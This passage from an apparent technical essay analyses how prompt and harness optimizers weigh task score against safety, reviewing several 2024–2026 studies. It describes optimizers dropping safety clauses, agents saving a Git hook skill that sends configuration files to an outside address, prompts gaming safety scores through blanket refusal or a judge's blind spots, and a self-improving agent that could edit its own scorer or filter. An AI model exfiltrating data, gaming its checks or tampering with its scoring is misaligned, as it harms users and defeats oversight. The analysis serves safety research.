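Here $S(H)$ is the task score under instructions $H$, $G(H)$ is a safety score, and $\lambda$ is the price of safety in units of task score. Let $G$ be the share of scored cases without a violation. If a share $b$ of the scored cases are binding, and the clause prevents a violation in a share $g$ of those, then including the clause raises $G$ by $bg$ and lowers $S$ by the clause cost $C$. On average, the clause survives only if

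$$\lambda > \frac{C}{b\,g}$$

Suppose a clause lowers the task score by two points and changes the agent's behavior on 60 percent of binding cases. If 5 percent of the scored cases are binding, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about 0.67. If the developer measures safety on a separate set in which every case is binding, $\lambda$ only has to exceed about 0.03. A developer who chose 0.5 as a compromise would lose the clause in the first design but keep it in the second.

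Each violation that the clause prevents also leaves one of the file agent's jobs unfinished. If both scores come from the same fifty jobs, $\lambda$ therefore has to exceed 1 for the clause to survive, whether six of the jobs require a deletion or twenty. If safety is scored on a separate set, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.12 when six jobs require a deletion and 0.40 when twenty do, so a value that protects the clause on one set of jobs may be too low on another.

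These thresholds are break-even points, and near them luck still affects which version scores higher. In the earlier comparison on separate sets of 100 tasks, the agent succeeded on 72 percent without the clause and 70 percent with it. Suppose it also breaks the rule in 80 percent of binding cases without the clause and 20 percent with it. At $\lambda = 1$ and 5 percent binding cases, the version with the clause scores higher only about 56 percent of the time. If one edit in ten deletes the clause, the clause has about a 41 percent chance of surviving 20 rounds, compared with 28 percent when the score ignores safety. With a separate set of 100 binding cases, the version with the clause would score higher almost every time.

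### Trials of combined scores

*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an early optimizer of this kind, called SoS, which uses GPT-3.5 to improve prompts for simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. SoS works on one objective at a time. It shows the model examples of answers that failed on that objective, asks for a better prompt, and repeats until the best candidate improves by no more than a small threshold. It then does the same for the other objective, combines pairs of prompts, and ranks the results by a weighted sum of their scores on the two objectives. For the safety objective, which the paper calls security, a separate judge model rated how well harmful requests from six categories were handled.

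The trade-off was clearest on a spelling task:

| Method | Accuracy | Security |
|---|---|---|
| PhaseEvo, optimizing accuracy only | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| PromptBreeder, optimizing accuracy only | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| SoS, all weight on accuracy | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| SoS, equal weights | 61.0% | 93.3% |

(The paper's labels for the extreme weights appear to be swapped, so the third row is labeled to match the scores.) With equal weights, accuracy fell by ten points and security rose by 49. In the formula above, that result scores higher for any $\lambda$ over 0.20.

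On the other tasks in this comparison, ignoring security often did no harm. Three of the four accuracy-only optimizers reached at least 96 percent security on the sentiment task, and three reached at least 91 percent on the animal classification task. Sinha and colleagues don't report how secure the starting prompts were, so even the low figures may not reflect a decline.

On the animal task, the schedule for alternating between objectives made a large difference. When the optimizer worked on each objective until progress stopped, the prompts it collected averaged 96.8 percent accuracy and 78.5 percent security. When it switched after every edit, accuracy averaged 98.7 percent but security only 4.6 percent. These averages cover all the prompts from the search, not just the winners. On the sentiment task, the two schedules gave identical results. Still, an optimizer can evidently alternate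 between two objectives and produce prompts that do poorly on one of them.

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, apply a weighted sum to whole harnesses:

$$R(h) = \text{accuracy}(h) + \lambda_s\,\text{safety}(h) - \lambda_t\,\text{tokens}(h)$$

They set $\lambda_s$ to 1 and weighted token use so that 1,000 tokens offset one point of accuracy. With these weights, the two-point clause in the example would have a net gain of one point on the mixed set, and an extra 1,000 tokens of work per task would cancel that gain. Claude Code wrote the candidates, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran them.

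The safety tests used requests that are dangerous only for certain users, such as an order for a bottle of tequila from someone with hepatitis. Half of a harness's score came from refusing these requests, and half came from helping ordinary users with similar ones. Averaged over 12 models, MoMHa scored 0.781, while a search method that optimized only for accuracy scored 0.569.

The accuracy-only method searched only on seven sets of synthetic tasks, such as mathematics, coding and database queries. For the three safety sets, it used a ready-made harness that no search had changed, according to an appendix to the paper. The figure of 0.569 therefore comes from an unoptimized harness, so the gap doesn't show that searching for accuracy erodes safety. The figure is also close to the 0.5 that a harness would get by refusing every request or by granting every request. The result does show that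 search can improve safety when safety counts toward the score.

The gap is also weak evidence about whether safety survives pressure from other tasks. Mukherjee and Tanjim ran a separate search for each set, so the harnesses that scored 0.781 had been written for the safety tests. None of their variants removed only the safety term from the objective. Removing a file of written safety guidance lowered the score to 0.716, and giving the optimizer model only a combined number instead of full records lowered it to 0.754. But in a later check on one safety set, the search did better without its written guidance, so the value of that file is uncertain.

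### A limit instead of a price

A developer may not want any gain in task score to compensate for frequent violations. The alternative is a constraint:

$$\max_H\; S(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(H) \le \tau$$

where $V(H)$ is the violation rate on binding cases and $\tau$ is the highest rate the developer will accept. A common way to solve such problems uses the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(H,\lambda) = S(H) - \lambda\,\bigl(V(H) - \tau\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

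This is a weighted sum again, but now the program adjusts the price. After each round, it can set

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V(H) - \tau)\bigr)$$

with a step size $\eta$, so the price rises while the current prompt breaks the limit and falls while the prompt respects it.

In the earlier example of the two-point clause, the violation rate is 80 percent without the clause and 20 percent with it. With a limit of 25 percent, a step size of 0.1 and a penalty weight that starts at zero, the program first selects the version without the clause. That version exceeds the limit by 55 points, so the weight rises to 0.055, above the break-even value of 0.033, and the program switches to the version with the clause. That version is five points below the limit, so the weight falls by 0.005 per round. After five rounds it reaches 0.030, and the program selects the unsafe version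 again. Adjusting the weight can thus guide a search, but the program still has to apply the limit itself when it chooses the prompt to deploy.

*Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies that final choice. The program starts with a fixed list of prompts and a limited number of test runs. After each round, it ranks the prompts that appear to meet the limit by their main score, places the others below them in order of how nearly they meet it, and drops the lowest. The proof gives special attention to "deceivers", prompts that break the limit but have a better main score than the best acceptable prompt. A prompt without its safety clause would often be a deceiver.

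For one version of the method, they prove that the chance of missing the best acceptable prompt falls exponentially as the budget grows. The proof assumes that each score is a linear function of known features of the prompt. The rate depends on the square of the smallest margin. For a limit on violations, the margin between the best acceptable prompt $H^*$ and a rival $H$ is

$$\Delta(H) = \min\bigl\{\max\bigl(V(H)-\tau,\; S(H^*)-S(H)\bigr),\; \tau - V(H^*)\bigr\}$$

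In the example, the version without the clause breaks the limit by 55 points, which is easy to detect. The version with the clause meets it by only five points, and this smaller margin determines how many tests are needed. Halving it would require about four times as many tests for the same guarantee. A limit that the best prompt barely meets therefore takes many tests to enforce, and a test may reject a safe prompt by mistake.

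Li and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts for summarizing news, with a constraint on length but not on safety. With a large enough budget, it achieved more than 80 percent of the best acceptable prompt's score in one of the four combinations of dataset and model and more than 90 percent in another, while spreading the tests evenly achieved 20 to 50 percent. These scores gave full credit to prompts that fell short of the brevity target by up to a tenth. The same tolerance would be dangerous for a safety clause. If the developer required obedience in 95 percent of binding cases, a prompt could pass with 85.5 percent, violating the clause almost three times as often as the developer intended to allow.

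### Keeping several candidates

Pareto selection postpones the choice of a price or limit. It discards a prompt $H$ only if some other prompt $H'$ satisfies

$$S(H') \ge S(H) \quad \text{and} \quad V(H') \le V(H)$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. GEPA also keeps a Pareto front, but its objectives are the individual tasks, while the objectives here are the task score and the violation rate. If the file agent's clause lowers violations at all, the version with the clause remains on the front until the optimizer finds one that is at least as safe and scores at least as well. The size of the clause cost doesn't matter.

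The Pareto front can also include compromises that no weighted sum would select. Suppose prompt A scores 80 percent with violations in 50 percent of binding cases, B scores 74 percent with violations in 10 percent, and C scores 73 percent with no violations. B beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.10 and beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.15, so no value of $\lambda$ selects B. But B is on the front, and it is the best choice if violations are limited to 10 percent of binding cases.

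Someone still has to pick one prompt from the Pareto front, and choosing by task score alone, as GEPA does, would discard the safety clause. The front may also keep a prompt that refuses every task, because its violation rate is zero.

### What safety signals added to learned skills

Mao and colleagues' August 2026 study of skills compares safety signals with signals about usefulness alone. Each of its 25 episodes had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones in alternating blocks of three. After each block, the agent's method updated a skill library that started empty. Three harmless tasks in a new session then tested the final library. In one episode, a user asked the agent to create a Git hook (a script that runs during version-control operations) that sent local configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard convention. When a later request was only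 for standard hooks, the agent followed the saved skill and sent the files again.

The study covered 21 agent-method pairs, all running MiniMax-M2.7. Fifteen pairs completed more of the harmless learning tasks than an agent that saved no skills, and 17 completed more of the malicious ones. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. A developer who measured only useful work would have missed these safety problems.

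Ordinary task reward doesn't explain all of the harm, because some of the scores rewarded harm directly. As set up in the study, SkillsVote learned only from successes and counted a completed malicious task as one. EvoSkill treated a failure to carry out a malicious request as a problem to fix. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious blocks, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent, so the methods seldom produced harmful skills from harmless work. The study also concerns unsafe procedures that an agent adds rather than safety clauses that it deletes.

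Mao and colleagues added several kinds of control to two of the methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill, in the agent OpenClaw. One could demote or retire skills based only on whether they helped with harmless work. Another, SafeEvolve, also used one model to look for unsafe steps, a second to remove them, and a record of the harm that followed each skill's use. (A different method from September 2026 has the same name.) A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepted a repaired skill only if it still worked on a small set of harmless tasks. SecureClaw, an existing tool, applied fixed security rules. The table shows the results for the new session.

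| Control | Harm, AutoSkill | Harm, EvoSkill | Harm, average | Useful work completed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 28.0% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Utility signals only | 16.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 9.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 6.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Utility signals alone cut average harm by more than half, which complicates the argument that selection on task reward erodes safety. The whole reduction came from EvoSkill. Without controls, its skills already raised useful work above the level of an agent with no saved skills, and utility signals raised it further, from 40.0 to 64.0 percent. The dangerous skills may therefore have been among the less useful ones that this control demoted or retired. AutoSkill's unsafe skills, however, often contained a useful procedure, and utility signals raised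 its useful work from 66.7 to 80.0 percent while barely changing harm. Selection on usefulness can thus coincide with a large improvement in safety, but it gives little protection against skills that are both useful and unsafe.

The extra benefit of safety signals is less certain than the averages suggest. Each average covers 150 tasks, so the difference is between six harmful results with SafeEvolve and twelve with the utility-only control. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. Safety signals more clearly reduced the retrieval of unsafe skills, from 30.7 percent of tasks under the utility-only control to 8.7 percent under SafeEvolve. They also clearly reduced useful work, from 108 completed tasks to 61.

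The three formulations lead to different choices from this table. Pareto selection keeps SecureClaw, SafeEvolve and the utility-only control, and drops SafeEvolve-UP because SecureClaw did better on both measures. A 5 percent limit on harm favors SecureClaw. Under a weighted sum, a developer would prefer SecureClaw to the utility-only control if avoiding one harmful result is worth more than 3.6 completed tasks, and would prefer SafeEvolve to SecureClaw only if it is worth more than 29. The figure of 29 rests on a difference of one harmful result, so it is little more than an illustration. Any developer who picks one of these controls implicitly accepts some exchange rate between harmful results and completed tasks.

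### A safety score can mislead too

A safety score is a proxy for what the developer wants, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. In a sample of 450 runs, the main judge used by Mao and colleagues missed 18 of the runs that a majority of three human annotators had labeled harmful, or about one in ten of the runs labeled that way. A search that selects prompts for a low measured violation rate could favor prompts with violations the judge tends to miss. The judge's error rate before optimization would then understate its error rate on the winning prompt.

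One way to check whether a search has exploited its judge is to re-score the winner with a judge the search didn't use. Mukherjee and Tanjim had GPT-5.4 re-score 120 safety examples already scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second judge gave MoMHa a slightly lower score on one safety set and higher scores on the other two, so there is no sign that the search had exploited the first judge. Mao and colleagues also used a second judge, from a model family that wasn't used to build the tests. It agreed with the human majority 93.6 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Neither check would catch a mistake that both judges share.

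Some safety measures are too narrow to help with selection. Besides the tests with user profiles, MoMHa has a code-safety score based on checks such as whether a program avoids forbidden commands. A filter rejects any program that fails these checks, so every remaining candidate scores 1.00. The score can't distinguish a harness that asks before deleting from one that doesn't. The accuracy-only method scored zero on two sets because its programs weren't valid Python, a defect that isn't obviously dangerous.

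#### Refusing everything

If the safety score is measured only on harmful requests, a prompt can score well by making the model refuse as much as possible. SoS's instructions to its optimizer model define a security mistake as helping with a malicious task, and they count a stock refusal or a request for more information as safe. The accuracy objective prevents refusals on the task the prompt was written for, but neither objective penalizes refusals of other harmless requests.

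MoMHa's symmetrical score discourages blanket refusal, which earns only 0.5. But giving harmful and harmless requests equal weight may not reflect actual use. If 99 of every 100 real requests are harmless, a prompt whose refusal rate rises by ten percentage points for both kinds keeps the same score, even though it turns away about 99 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. The developer has to choose weights that account for how often each kind of request occurs and how severe the harm would be.

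Harm can also fall because an agent does less. With SafeEvolve, useful work fell by 24 percent relative to no control, while harm fell by 81 percent. Reduced activity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in harm, though it may explain part of it.

#### Penalties that a large gain can cancel

With any finite $\lambda$, an edit could still gain enough points to outweigh the penalty for its violations. At $\lambda = 1$, the two-point clause is worth a net one point on the mixed set. If a rewrite drops it while adding advice that gains fifteen points, the score still rises by fourteen. A later edit could restore the clause and gain the extra point, but only if the optimizer model proposes it and the test is precise enough to detect such a small improvement.

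SafeEvolve ranks skills by a weighted sum that adds estimated usefulness and subtracts estimated risk. It also retires a skill after two harmful uses or when its estimated risk reaches 0.6. In the full system, the agent never again retrieved any of the 169 skills that reached the limit for harmful uses. When Mao and colleagues switched off only retirement, the agent retrieved 144 of 150 such skills again. The risk penalty in the ranking was evidently too small to prevent this.

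Retiring skills under a hard limit reduced the share of useful work the agent completed in the new session from 60.7 percent to 40.7 percent, while harmful results fell only from eight to six. Some of the retired skills must have been valuable, and a somewhat higher limit might have kept more of them without much additional harm.

#### Limits without enough evidence

A limit on violations protects a safety clause only if the test has enough binding cases to measure the violation rate. The test needs more of these cases when the best prompt's violation rate is close to the limit.

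The limit may also be impossible to meet. Li and colleagues assume that at least one prompt on the list meets it. If none does, their method still returns a prompt, usually the one that appears closest to meeting the limit. For a safety clause, validated rollback would be better.

#### When the optimizer can reach the scorer

A self-improving agent might raise its safety score by changing how the program calculates it. MoMHa reduces this risk by inspecting each generated harness before running it. The filter rejects code that tries to open files, use the network or start other programs, with exceptions for tasks that need some of those commands. The harness then runs in a sandbox with limits on time, tokens and calls to the model. The optimizer model also can't see the final test examples or the correct answers in its run history.

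These controls cover the programs the optimizer model writes. The optimizer model itself can access the files that hold earlier code, records and scores, and Mukherjee and Tanjim don't describe testing whether it could alter them. A safer arrangement would give it read-only copies and keep the scoring program on a separate system.

Filters of this kind can also block harmless work. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude as the optimizer model, its programs for mathematics and coding used a forbidden Python function that looks up a named attribute. The filter rejected them, and the system fell back to a basic harness that scored almost zero. If the optimizer had been able to edit the filter, removing that rule would have raised its score. The score would not have distinguished this change from removing a rule that kept the harness away from the scorer.
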